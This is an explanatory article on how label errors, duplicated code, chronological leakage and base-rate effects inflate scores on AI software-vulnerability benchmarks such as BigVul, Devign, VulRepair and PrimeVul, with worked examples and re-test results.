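# How Dataset Artifacts Inflate Measured AI Security Capabilities

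## How vulnerability benchmarks are built and scored

A vulnerability benchmark is a collection of software security problems with known answers. Researchers use it to measure how well an AI system can find, reproduce, exploit or repair security flaws. Some benchmarks hold hundreds of thousands of short pieces of code, each labeled "vulnerable" or "safe". Others give the AI system a whole program and a set of tools, and check whether it can break in or repair the flaw. AI developers, governments and security teams treat the scores as evidence about how much AI could help people defend or attack software.

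Many of these collections contain dataset artifacts, which are features of how people built the data that change scores without reflecting the ability being tested. The effect can be large. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) scored one model at 68% on a popular dataset and 3% on one they had assembled more carefully. Most artifacts enter when researchers collect code, label it, or divide it into training and test sets.

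### Vulnerabilities and the public records of them

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program's code that causes harm when someone exploits it. The standard definition, reproduced on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) page *Vulnerabilities* (2022), covers harm to confidentiality (an attacker reads private data), integrity (an attacker alters data) and availability (the system stops working). For example, a program might set aside room for a 64-character name but never check the length of the name it receives. A longer name then overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters well can sometimes make the program run the attacker's commands. The fix may be one added line that rejects names that are too long.

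The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each vulnerability in its catalog a unique identifier, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, authorized organizations assign the identifiers and publish a record for each, ideally when the vulnerability first becomes public.

NIST lists all of these records in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and adds details such as severity scores and affected products. Until April 2026, it aimed to do this for every record. It now adds details only to records that meet its priority criteria, because submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for 2024 at over 40,000, and *2026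 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Researchers who build datasets from the NVD therefore have far more records to work with than before, but many of those records have less expert annotation.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a separate list that sorts flaws by type, whereas a CVE number identifies one occurrence of a flaw in one product. MITRE's *New to CWE* gives the example of CWE-798, the use of hard-coded credentials, where a developer has written a password into the source code and administrators cannot change it. The overlong name above is a case of CWE-787, an out-of-bounds write.

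### From repaired code to labeled data

A machine-learning detector needs thousands of examples of flawed code, and finding them by hand is slow even for experts. Researchers therefore work backward from repairs. Open-source projects publish their history as a series of commits, which are recorded changes to the code. A vulnerability-fixing commit is one that repairs a security flaw, so the code just before it should contain that flaw. The usual recipe runs as follows:

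1. Collect vulnerability-fixing commits, by following links from CVE records and bug trackers or by searching commit messages for security keywords.
2. Find every function that the commit changed (a function is a named block of code that does one job) and label its earlier version "vulnerable".
3. Label the later version "safe", along with the functions in the same files that the commit left alone.
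4. Delete exact copies, a step that some teams skip.
5. Split the functions at random, typically 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test.

In *DIVERSEVUL*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) began with 29 websites that track security issues and kept the two with the most links to commits. Because developers link to the commit that created a flaw as well as the one that fixed it, the team dropped links from comments containing "introduced" or "first included", and checked every commit that changed ten or more functions by hand. They ended with 18,945 functions labeled vulnerable and 330,492 labeled safe, from 7,514 commits.

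The second step is the weak point because it relies on the assumption that a fixing commit changes only flawed functions. In a hypothetical image library, the function read_chunk copies data from a file without checking the length. A developer adds the check and makes read_chunk return an error code when the data is too long. The developer then edits the two functions that call it, load_png and load_gif, to show the error to the user. The commit changes three functions, although only read_chunk was flawed.

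The recipe labels the earlier versions of all three as vulnerable, so two of the three labels are wrong. Ding and colleagues often found such edits when they read real commits. Developers who fix one function also change how other functions call it, add error reporting elsewhere, or tidy the spacing.

The random split adds a second problem because it can put similar functions in both the training and test sets. If the old load_gif lands in the test set, there is about an 80% chance that the old load_png is in the training set. The two functions are nearly the same text, since they do the same job for two file formats, so a model that has seen load_png labeled "vulnerable" can recognize the resemblance and give load_gif the same label. The benchmark counts this as a correct detection, even though load_gif was harmless. A model that understood the code would call load_gif safe and be marked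 wrong.

The repaired read_chunk may also be in the training set while the flawed one is in the test set, so the model has trained on code written later than the code it is judging. Ding and colleagues found real commits that repaired the same flaw in the same way in several functions, with those functions split between the training and test sets.

Four datasets of this general kind recur throughout the literature:

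- BigVul is a collection of C and C++ code for which Fan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, crawled the CVE database and followed its links to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub.
- CVEfixes (2021) also starts from CVE records, with an automated pipeline that its makers can rerun as new records appear, and covers 27 programming languages.
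- DiverseVul is the dataset of Chen and colleagues, with C and C++ code from 797 projects.
- Devign (2019) draws its public data from two projects, the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU.

Devign took more human labor than the others. Three security researchers spent about 600 hours deciding which commits fixed vulnerabilities. But they judged whole commits, and every function that a fixing commit changed was labeled vulnerable. Of the 227 studies that Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed, 53 used Devign, 50 BigVul, 21 DiverseVul and 14 CVEfixes, so an error in one of these datasets can affect dozens of published results.

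### What the scores count

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 functions, of which 200 are vulnerable. The counts below are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Safe functions | 280 | 9,520 | 9,800 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of functions that are vulnerable, in this example 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 120 out of 400, or 30%. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flagged, 120 out of 200, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of safe functions that the detector flagged, 280 out of 9,800, or 2.9%.

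The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 40% here. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by raising an alarm on everything when flaws are rare. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can then be high even for a detector that finds no flaws. This detector has an accuracy of 96.4%, and one that never raised an alarm would have 98%.

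F1 is the field's most common measure. *Direction for Detection* (Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 87 highly cited works on machine-learning detectors and found it in 68 of them. F1 has its own weakness, because it changes with the base rate. If the same detector is given 10,000 functions, half of them vulnerable, it still finds 60% of the flaws and still raises false alarms on 2.9% of the safe functions, but its precision rises from 30% to 95% and its F1 from 40% to 74%. Nearly half of the functions in Devign are labeled vulnerable, against roughly 5% in BigVul and DiverseVul, so F1 scores on Devign and BigVul are not comparable.

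A low false positive rate can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues' best model had a rate of 3.5%. In a project with 20,000 functions, nearly all of them safe, that means about 700 false alarms to review. Ristea and colleagues recommend reporting recall at a fixed, low false positive rate, which is closer to what a working security team needs to know.

Another remedy is paired evaluation. The tester gives the model a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and the model earns credit only if it judges both correctly. Random guessing gets about 25% of pairs right, and labeling every function vulnerable gets none. A model that recognizes only how risky code generally looks does badly on pairs, because the two versions often differ by just a line or two.

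### Classifiers, agents and dangerous-capability evaluations

The detectors described so far are classifiers, which take in a piece of code and return a label. In the survey by Ristea and colleagues, 86% of the works only classified code as vulnerable or not, and 63% evaluated single functions in isolation. A single function often doesn't contain enough information to determine whether it is vulnerable. For example, if every function that calls read_chunk already checked the length of the data, read_chunk would be harmless without its own check, but its code alone would not show that.

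An agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing what to do next. It works inside a running environment that may contain a project's full source code, testing tools or a live server to attack. The grader can then check the agent's work by running code and observing the outcome. One common task is to produce a proof-of-concept input, which shows that a vulnerability exists by triggering it. If the program crashes in the expected way, the agent passes. Grading by execution removes much of the guesswork in labeling functions as vulnerable or not, but it requires a sound grading program and an environment that does not contain the answer.

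A large example is the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, which held the finals in 2025. Ristea and colleagues describe the setup in a later revision of their survey. The organizers planted 63 vulnerabilities in versions of 24 open-source projects, and the teams' systems had to find, trigger and repair each one. The organizers kept the test projects secret until the contest and restricted internet access during it.

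Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. AI developers use them to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. In cybersecurity, most are agent tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or writing a working exploit. Developers can overestimate a model's danger if its score is inflated, or miss a real danger if the score is too low.

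### The kinds of dataset artifact

Duplicates are the simplest kind of dataset artifact. A near-duplicate matches another sample except for small differences such as spacing or names. When one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, information about test samples reaches the model through its training data, which is called train-test leakage. The model can then answer correctly from memory. Near-duplicates are easy to miss. Chen and colleagues checked DiverseVul for duplicates by comparing each function's MD5 hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, but a single extra space changes the hash completely. Ding and colleagues later removed the spacing and found copies that the hash comparison had missed.

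Chronological leakage is train-test leakage in which a model trains on code written later than the code it is tested on, as with the repaired read_chunk. Splitting the data by date prevents it. Few of the works surveyed by Ristea and colleagues split their data by date. Many used random splits because earlier papers had, which kept the results comparable.

Language models bring a further problem, pre-training contamination, which is the presence of test material, or discussion of it, in the text a model is first trained on. Much of this text comes from the internet, and it can include public code and published benchmarks. Testers try to avoid contamination by using vulnerabilities that became public after the model's knowledge cut-off, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. This is a partial safeguard because, as Ristea and colleagues point out, a benchmark released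 after the cut-off may contain code that is years older.

Solution contamination happens during the test. An agent may find the published fix online, or an answer file that the benchmark's builders forgot to delete. This can happen even if the model's training data was clean, but it cannot affect a classifier that is given a single function and has no tools.

Irrelevant cues are features that correlate with the right answer in the dataset but have nothing to do with security. In SARD, a NIST collection that includes artificial test programs, some vulnerable samples have the word "bad" in their variable names. Most cues are less obvious. Chen and colleagues got an F1 of 49% on projects represented in the training data and 9.4% on projects that were not. They were unsure why, but suggested that the models may have learned coding habits particular to each project.

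Label noise, meaning wrong labels in the dataset, often lowers scores. In the invented commit, the answer key marks the earlier versions of all three changed functions as vulnerable, but only read_chunk is. A perfect detector would flag only read_chunk, giving it 100% precision, 33% recall and an F1 of 50%. Missing labels have a similar effect. In the DARPA finals, the teams also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, which would count as false alarms under an answer key limited to the planted flaws.

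Duplicates can also lower scores when the copies carry opposite labels. If developers fix a function twice, the recipe labels the version between the fixes as safe because it follows the first fix, and as vulnerable because it precedes the second. Ding and colleagues found identical functions with contradictory labels in BigVul, which give a model conflicting examples during training. A dataset may therefore contain both artifacts that raise scores and artifacts that lower them, and the only way to find an artifact's net effect is to remove it and rerun the test.

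## Duplicated code in the LineVul and VulRepair tests

LineVul is a classifier that flags vulnerable functions, and VulRepair is a model that writes repairs for them. When researchers removed the duplicates from both sets of tests and ran them again, LineVul's score barely changed on one dataset and fell by 82% on another. VulRepair's success rate fell from 44% to between 9% and 13%.

### An audit of four datasets

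*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) audited four collections of C and C++ functions that were labeled in different ways. BigVul's labels are based on CVE records, and Devign's on developers' commits. D2A's are based on static analysis, in which a tool searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. D2A's makers ran the tool on the code before and after bug-fixing commits, and labeled a function vulnerable if a warning about it disappeared. Juliet consists of artificial programs generated from known flaw patterns.

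The audit measured five attributes, four of them from the international data-quality standard ISO/IEC 25012. Croft and colleagues added uniqueness themselves.

- Accuracy is the share of "vulnerable" labels that are right.
- Uniqueness is the share of functions that have no near-duplicate with the same label.
- Consistency is the share of functions that have no exact copy with the opposite label.
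- Completeness is the share of functions with no missing code.
- Currentness is how closely the code in the older half of a dataset resembles the code in the newer half.

To check the labels' accuracy, two authors independently read 70 functions labeled vulnerable from each dataset. They read the description of the flaw and the fixing commit, then decided whether the changed lines in that function were related to the flaw. They did not test whether an attacker could exploit it, and they counted doubtful labels as correct. Their agreement was 0.627 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled disagreements by discussion. With 70 functions per dataset, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

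| Dataset | Functions | Share labeled vulnerable | Wrong "vulnerable" labels | Functions with near-duplicates | Functions with conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 188,636 | 5.8% | 46% | 17% | 0.1% |
| Devign | 27,318 | 45.6% | 20% | 10% | 0.9% |
| D2A | 1,295,623 | 1.4% | 71% | 98% | 47% |
| Juliet | 253,002 | 36.8% | 0% | 84% | 25% |

Between 20% and 71% of the vulnerable labels in the three real-world datasets were wrong, although other auditors have reported different figures for Devign. Croft and colleagues give the overall range of duplication as 17% to 99%, but their figures for individual datasets range from 10% for Devign to 98% for D2A.

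The wrong labels had different causes in each dataset. In Devign, 9 of the 14 errors were edits that were unrelated to the flaw or that tidied up around the fix, like the changes to load_png and load_gif in the invented image library. In BigVul, 15 of the 32 errors came from linking a CVE record to the wrong commit, and the browser project Chromium was the main source of these. All 50 errors in D2A came from commits that were not security fixes or from false alarms by the tool. For example, the word "memory" in a commit message could be enough for an ordinary change to be treated as a security fix.

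Croft and colleagues also trained a model on each dataset and scored it on the functions they had checked by hand. Precision fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 80% on D2A when they replaced the original labels with corrected ones. These falls are less informative than they look, because the original labels marked every function in this test as vulnerable, so no alarm could count as false before the correction. The falls are a little larger than the error rates in the table, which means the models were at least as likely to flag mislabeled functions as truly vulnerable ones.

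The team looked for duplicates with a detector from *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018). The detector lists the names and literal values in each piece of code and measures the overlap between two lists as the number of items they share divided by the number of items in either. Two pieces are near-duplicates if the overlap exceeds 80% when repeated items count once and 70% when they count separately.

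Many of the copies were versions of the same function from different dates. Others were renamed copies or sets of similar functions, such as one that starts a process and one that stops it. D2A had an average of 57 duplicates for each distinct function because its makers could add the same function once for every line the tool flagged. Two of its six projects, FFmpeg and Libav, also share much of their code because Libav began as a copy of FFmpeg.

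### LineVul with and without duplicates

Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022) built the LineVul classifier on CodeBERT, a language model pre-trained on code. They reported an F1 of 91% on BigVul's functions, compared with 35% for the system they considered the previous state of the art.

Croft and colleagues trained LineVul afresh on each of the four datasets, five times each, with the usual random 80/10/10 split. They scored it on the full test set, then scored it again after deleting every test function that had a near-duplicate in the training set. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four cells of the table of alarms:

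MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms, TN the number of safe functions that raised no alarm, and FN the number of missed flaws. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. The hypothetical detector that found 120 of 200 flaws and raised 280 false alarms would score 0.41.

| Dataset | Recall, full test set | Recall, duplicates removed | MCC, full test set | MCC, duplicates removed | Change in MCC |
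|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2A | 63.0% | 4.9% | 0.774 | 0.141 | −82% |
| Devign | 42.8% | 39.9% | 0.284 | 0.244 | −14% |
| Juliet | 94.5% | 79.9% | 0.909 | 0.814 | −10% |
| BigVul | 76.5% | 76.2% | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0% |

On D2A, LineVul found nearly two-thirds of the vulnerable functions when duplicates were included, but only one in twenty of those without a copy in the training set. The drops on Devign and Juliet were smaller but statistically significant. The drop on Juliet was small for a dataset with so many duplicates, perhaps because its generator uses a limited set of patterns, so a program without a close copy in the training set can still follow a pattern that LineVul has learned.

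D2A also had an artifact that lowered scores. Nearly half of its functions had an exact copy with the opposite label, and LineVul made no correct detections when trained on the raw data. Croft and colleagues had to delete the "safe" copies before they could train a working classifier, so the D2A results in the table already include that repair. Anyone who fixed only the conflicting labels would have seen the MCC rise from 0 to about 0.75 and might have concluded that the dataset was now sound.

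The BigVul result suggests that duplicates are sometimes harmless, but it doesn't show that BigVul scores are reliable. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained a different model, UniXcoder, on BigVul. It scored 0.776 on held-out BigVul functions but 0.519 on BenchVul, a hand-checked collection that shares no functions with the training data. BenchVul also has a different mix of flaws, so several things probably contributed to the lower score.

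### The leak in VulRepair's test

VulRepair takes a vulnerable function, with its CWE type and markers around the flawed lines, and generates replacement code. In the original test, it produced 50 candidate repairs for each function. A repair counted as a success, or "perfect prediction", if any candidate exactly matched the developer's fix. The VulRepair paper merged BigVul and CVEfixes into a dataset of 8,482 pairs of flawed and repaired code, split it at random, and reported a success rate of 44%.

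Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, at first accepted this result. They became suspicious when they reran the test and read individual repairs, some of which used information present only in the fixed code. Suppose the fix to read_chunk compares the length with a new constant, MAX_CHUNK_V2, that appears nowhere in the flawed version. A model working only from the flawed version would be very unlikely to produce that exact name. If a model repeatedly produces such names, the most likely explanation is that its training data included the fixes.

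VulRepair's data combines BigVul and CVEfixes, which both draw on CVE records and share many fixes. The random split put copies of the same fixes in both the training and test sets. Of the 1,706 test items, 91 were repeats of other test items. Yadav and Wilson found that 796 of the remaining 1,615, or 49%, were also in the training set.

Yadav and Wilson removed this overlap in two ways, for VulRepair and for three other code models trained on the same repairs. They first deleted the 796 shared items from the training set, which kept the whole test but left only 4,387 training examples. Separately, they kept all 5,183 training examples and deleted the shared items from the test set, leaving only 819 test items. They trained each model six times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

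| Model | Original data | Shared items removed from training | Shared items removed from test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulRepair | 40.4% | 8.9% | 13.2% |
| CodeBERT | 33.2% | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 38.5% | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| UniXcoder | 41.0% | 4.8% | 9.1% |

Their VulRepair runs on the original data averaged a little below the published 44%, and the best reached 43.5%. They attribute the gap between the last two columns to the amount of training data. This is plausible, but the two tests also used different items, and VulRepair's score in the last column ranged from 9.7% to 15.8% depending on the starting point.

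The first comparison missed some copies because their CWE tags differed. NIST had revised its records between the creation of BigVul and that of CVEfixes, so the same fix could appear under two flaw types. When Yadav and Wilson ignored the tags, the overlap rose to 923 of 1,595 test items (58%), and VulRepair's score fell further, to 7.1% or 10.3% depending on which set they cleaned. Performance on some kinds of flaw fell to zero. VulRepair had repaired 51% of the "use after free" cases, in which a program uses memory it has already released. After the cleaning, none of the four models repaired any of the 17 such cases left in the test.

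Two earlier re-tests found similar drops. *Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair* (2024), which introduced a competing system, VulMaster, reported that VulRepair fell from 44.2% to 10.2% after deduplication. In *How the Training Procedure Impacts the Performance of Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Patching*, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2024) allowed only ten candidate repairs and measured 6.9%, compared with the published 42%.

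Duplicates also inflated VulRepair's lead over an older system, VRepair. The VulRepair paper reported a lead of 21 percentage points. On the deduplicated data, the VulMaster paper reported 10.2% for VulRepair and 8.9% for VRepair, a lead of 1.3 points.

An outside review had not caught the problem. Yadav and Wilson point out that VulRepair's data had a badge from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and that the badge requires an independent audit.

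### How duplicates change an average

The effect of duplicates on a score follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a test has N items, and D of them also appear in the training data. The number of correct answers is D times the success rate on the duplicates, plus N − D times the success rate on the new items. Dividing by N, and writing d for the duplicated share D ÷ N, gives:

measured score = d × score on duplicates + (1 − d) × score on new items

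Allamanis gives an equation of the same form. Subtracting the score on new items from both sides gives the inflation:

inflation = d × (score on duplicates − score on new items)

So duplicates raise a score only if the model does better on them than on new items. LineVul's recall on BigVul was almost the same with and without duplicates, possibly because it did about as well on new items as on duplicates. The formula is exact for any score that is an average over items, such as accuracy, recall or the rate of perfect predictions, but not for precision, F1 or MCC.

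The formula can also test whether duplicates could explain the whole fall in a model's score. VulRepair scored 44% on the full test and about 13% on the new items. Its score on the duplicates is unknown, but if it were 100%, the maximum, then 0.44 = d + (1 − d) × 0.13, which gives d ≈ 36%. If the score were lower, d would have to be higher. Duplicates can therefore account for the whole fall only if they make up at least about 36% of the test, and Yadav and Wilson counted 49%, which is well above that.

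With d at 49%, the formula gives a score of about 76% on the duplicates, or 68% starting from the replicated 40.4%, so VulRepair had evidently not memorized every repair. But a model that scored the same on the duplicates and could not repair any new code would still have scored between 34% and 37% overall, well above any of the four models' scores on clean data.

These are estimates, because the formula assumes that the same model produced both scores, but Yadav and Wilson had to retrain. The 13% run fits the formula better because its training set still contained every distinct example, while the model behind the 9% result was trained on fewer.

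The same calculation can also show that a study missed duplicates. Mastropaolo and colleagues found about 40% of the test items in the training set and measured a fall from 42% to 6.9%. If those figures are right, the original model repaired about 95% of the duplicates, which seems too high for a model allowed only ten attempts. Yadav and Wilson later found another 259 test items that matched training items except for their CWE tags. Counting those too raises the duplicated share to about 55% and lowers the implied score on duplicates to about 71%, close to the other estimates.

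LineVul's recall on D2A fell from 63% to 5%, so at least 61% of the vulnerable functions in the test must have had copies in the training set.

Whether duplicates count as an artifact depends on the tool's intended use. Allamanis notes that they belong in a test if the tool will often be used on code that is already in its training data. Developers do copy flawed code between projects, so a detector that recognizes known flaws has some value, but a simple search for matching code could find many of them. The VulRepair paper presents its 44% result as evidence that the model could write repairs, but nearly half of the test items did not require writing one.

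### Better scores from clean training data

Yadav and Wilson argue that the datasets were too small and had too many errors, not that models are incapable of repairing vulnerabilities. To test this, they trained the models first on more than 500,000 ordinary bug fixes, with duplicates removed, and then on the cleaned vulnerability repairs. With 50 candidates per function, VulRepair's score rose from 10.3% to 18.7%, CodeBERT's from 5.4% to 24.6%, and UniXcoder's from 6.2% to 26.1%. VulRepair went from the best of the four models to the worst.

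Other teams also found that extra training on bug fixes helps. Mastropaolo and colleagues used it to raise VulRepair's score from 6.9% to 18.8%. The VulMaster team added examples from the CWE website to the bug fixes and measured a rise from 10.2% to 16.8%. According to Mastropaolo and colleagues, this benefit contradicts the original VulRepair work, which suggested that models could do without bug-fix training. Leaked answers may have hidden the benefit in that work, since a model that has memorized a repair gains little from learning how to write one.

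Some of the improvement may come from leakage. A large collection of bug fixes can easily include fixes for security flaws, and Yadav and Wilson found a clear case in VQM, a later repair system from VulRepair's developers. Of the 1,090 vulnerabilities in VQM's test set, 511 were also in the bug fixes used for its first stage of training. Yadav and Wilson did not retrain VQM without the shared examples, so the effect of the overlap on its reported 45% success rate with five candidates is unknown.

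They describe removing copies within the bug-fix collection for their own experiment, but not copies shared between that collection and the vulnerability test. Mastropaolo and colleagues, who used the same collection, show a bug fix that resembles a repair in the test as evidence that the two tasks are alike. But the two functions have the same name, need the same change, and differ mainly in how they lock a shared resource. They look like two versions of one function, and an exact comparison would miss the match. Haonan Li (2025), in a signed review of the Yadav and Wilson re-test, made the general point that models may also benefit from code that does the same thing but is written differently.

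The remaining test items also have faults. Yadav and Wilson examined 68 of them by hand, covering several of the most dangerous kinds of flaw. The CWE label was wrong in 38 (56%), and in 30 the function did not contain enough code to understand the flaw or the fix. Only 21 had neither problem. The scoring also counts a correct repair as a failure if it differs from the developer's version. When the VulMaster team gave the same test to GPT-4 without training it on the repairs, it scored 5.3%. These problems affect the scores both before and after deduplication, so they don't explain the fall, but they do make the cleaned scores a poor estimate of how many flaws a model could repair in practice. Li also objects that the re-test leaves out newer systems based on GPT-4 and OpenAI's o-series models, which by Li's recollection do much better.

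The VulRepair data is still in use. In *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis*, Sultana, Afreen and Eisty (2026) tested ten language models on this data, including models from Meta, Google and DeepSeek. They rebalanced the BigVul data before training but left the VulRepair data unchanged.

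## PrimeVul and the fall from 68% to 3%

PrimeVul is a dataset of C and C++ functions that Ding and colleagues built to avoid wrong labels, duplicates and chronological leakage. They trained StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, on BigVul, and its F1 was 68.26% on BigVul but 3.09% on PrimeVul. The F1 of four other models fell from between 63% and 67% to between 2% and 6%. When they trained StarCoder2 on PrimeVul instead, its F1 on PrimeVul was 18.05%.

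According to *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), these results helped make PrimeVul the usual benchmark for language models that detect vulnerabilities. But PrimeVul differs from BigVul in at least five ways that affect F1, and Ding and colleagues did not test each difference separately.

### Building PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues merged the security-related commits from BigVul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and CrossVul, which covers many programming languages. They left out Devign because many of its commits were unrelated to security.

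PrimeVul's deduplication deleted all spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function and computed an MD5 hash of the rest. If a function had the same hash before and after a commit, the commit had changed only its layout, so the process dropped the function. If two functions in the merged data had the same hash, it kept one.

They then used two rules to decide which functions to label vulnerable:

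- Under the "OneFunc" rule, a function is vulnerable if it is the only one that a security-related commit changed.
- Under the "NVDCheck" rule, a function is vulnerable if the description in the National Vulnerability Database names it. It also qualifies if the description names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

In the invented image library, the commit changed read_chunk and its two callers, load_png and load_gif, so the first rule does not apply. The second rule labels read_chunk vulnerable if the public record names it, but does not label the callers vulnerable. The team excluded any commit in which no function met either rule.

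The result was 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 755 projects. DiverseVul alone has 18,945 functions labeled vulnerable, so the rules discard well over half of the functions available with that label. They also favor flaws contained in a single function.

Finally, the team sorted the commits by date. The oldest 80% became the training set, the next 10% the tuning set and the newest 10% the test set, which has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 safe functions. All functions from one commit stay in the same set, so the repaired read_chunk cannot be in the training set while the flawed one is in the test set.

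### Label accuracy and copy rates

To check the labels, three PrimeVul authors read 50 functions labeled vulnerable from each of several sources and decided by majority vote whether each label was correct. They took the label accuracy figures for BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul from an earlier check by Chen and colleagues. They also counted how many vulnerable functions in each test set had an exact copy in the training set, ignoring spacing.

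| Dataset | Correct "vulnerable" labels | Vulnerable test functions with a copy in training |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN (labeled by hand) | 94% | not measured |
| PrimeVul, NVDCheck rule | 92% | 0% |
| PrimeVul, OneFunc rule | 86% | 0% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 3.3% |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| CrossVul | 47.8% | not measured |
| VulnPatchPairs (drawn from Devign) | 36% | not measured |
| BigVul | 25% | 12.7% |
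| Devign | 24% | 0.6% |

PrimeVul's labels are about as accurate as those of SVEN, which has only 417 vulnerable C and C++ functions. But each check covered just 50 functions, so the true accuracy of the NVDCheck rule could be between about 81% and 97%.

The figure for Devign is far below the 80% that Croft and colleagues found, mostly because the two teams defined a correct label differently. Ding and colleagues accepted a label only if the function was a security risk by itself. They judged 58% of the Devign sample irrelevant to security, and in another 18% the flaw was spread across several functions. They say Croft and colleagues also accepted some functions that only call a flawed one.

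The copy rate of 0% covers exact copies only, so near-duplicates with renamed variables can remain in PrimeVul.

### What changed between 68% and 3%

The table gives StarCoder2's results on F1 and two stricter measures: the share of flaws it found when Ding and colleagues limited its false positive rate to 0.5%, and the share of pairs it judged correctly in paired evaluation.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Flaws found at the 0.5% limit | Pairs correct |
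|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | 30.9% | 35.2% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 10.4% | 2.3% |

The score falls to 3% both because the test is harder and because the training data comes from a different dataset. Comparing 68% with 18% is a fairer way to measure how much BigVul inflates a model's score, because in each case the training and test data come from the same dataset. Even that gap combines the effects of differences in labels, duplicates, dates, base rate and choice of projects.

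PrimeVul's lower base rate would reduce a detector's F1 even if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same. About 5.8% of BigVul's functions are labeled vulnerable, compared with 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set. Suppose a detector has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 1% on both. In 10,000 BigVul functions, it finds 348 of the 580 vulnerable ones and raises 94 false alarms, for a precision of 79% and an F1 of 68%. In 10,000 PrimeVul functions, it finds 162 of 270 and raises 97 false alarms, for a precision of 62% and an F1 of 61%.

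StarCoder2's own error rates imply a somewhat larger base-rate effect. Its accuracy and F1 on BigVul imply a recall of about 71% and a false positive rate of about 2.2%, if 5.8% of the test functions were vulnerable. At PrimeVul's base rate, the same detector would have an F1 of about 56%. The base rate therefore explains perhaps 7 to 12 points of the 65-point drop in F1.

The score fell mostly because the model missed flaws. The published scores imply that the model trained on BigVul found about 12 of PrimeVul's 695 vulnerable functions and raised about 70 false alarms. The same model trained on PrimeVul found about 85 and raised about 160 false alarms. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 97.3% accurate on this test set, more accurate than any of the five models.

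Wrong labels probably account for more of the gap than the base rate does. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used an AI agent based on Claude Opus 5.0 to check every function labeled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul by running the code. The agent rebuilt each program as it stood before the fix, wrote inputs aimed at the suspected flaw, and compared what happened before and after the fix.

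The agent confirmed a label only if it could trace a real fault to the labeled function. To overturn one, it had to show that the disputed lines ran without a fault and explain from the source code why the function was not to blame. Failing to trigger a fault was not enough to overturn a label, so many stayed undecided.

One case closely resembles the invented image library. A commit to zstd, Facebook's compression software, changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. Only one was missing a check. The commit just added debugging messages to the other three.

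The agent confirmed 40% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels and overturned 43%. Zhang and Chen then scored detectors on BigVul with the corrected labels, without retraining them. LineVul's recall stayed at about 81%, but its precision fell from 91% to 47% and its F1 from 86% to 59%. CodeT5, another code model, fell from 88% to 61%, and three detectors that represent code as a graph fell by 4 to 11 points. On DiverseVul, scores fell by 5 to 9 points.

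Label noise can lower scores, but here it raised them because the training and test labels were produced by the same method. A model trained on BigVul can learn to flag the kinds of functions that fixing commits change, and flagging a harmless one like load_png counts as correct. Zhang and Chen also removed the undecided functions from the corrected test, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

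Duplicates probably matter less in this case. Croft and colleagues had found that LineVul scored the same on BigVul with and without near-duplicates.

The best evidence for the effect of dates comes from within PrimeVul. In *Reva*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained a detector on the older functions and first tested it by cross-validation, holding out each part of the training data in turn and keeping functions from the same commit together. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The detector's accuracy was 66.2% on the held-out older functions and 60.0% on the newer test set, so it lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Lbath and Amini attribute this drop, which a random split would have hidden, to changes in newer code.

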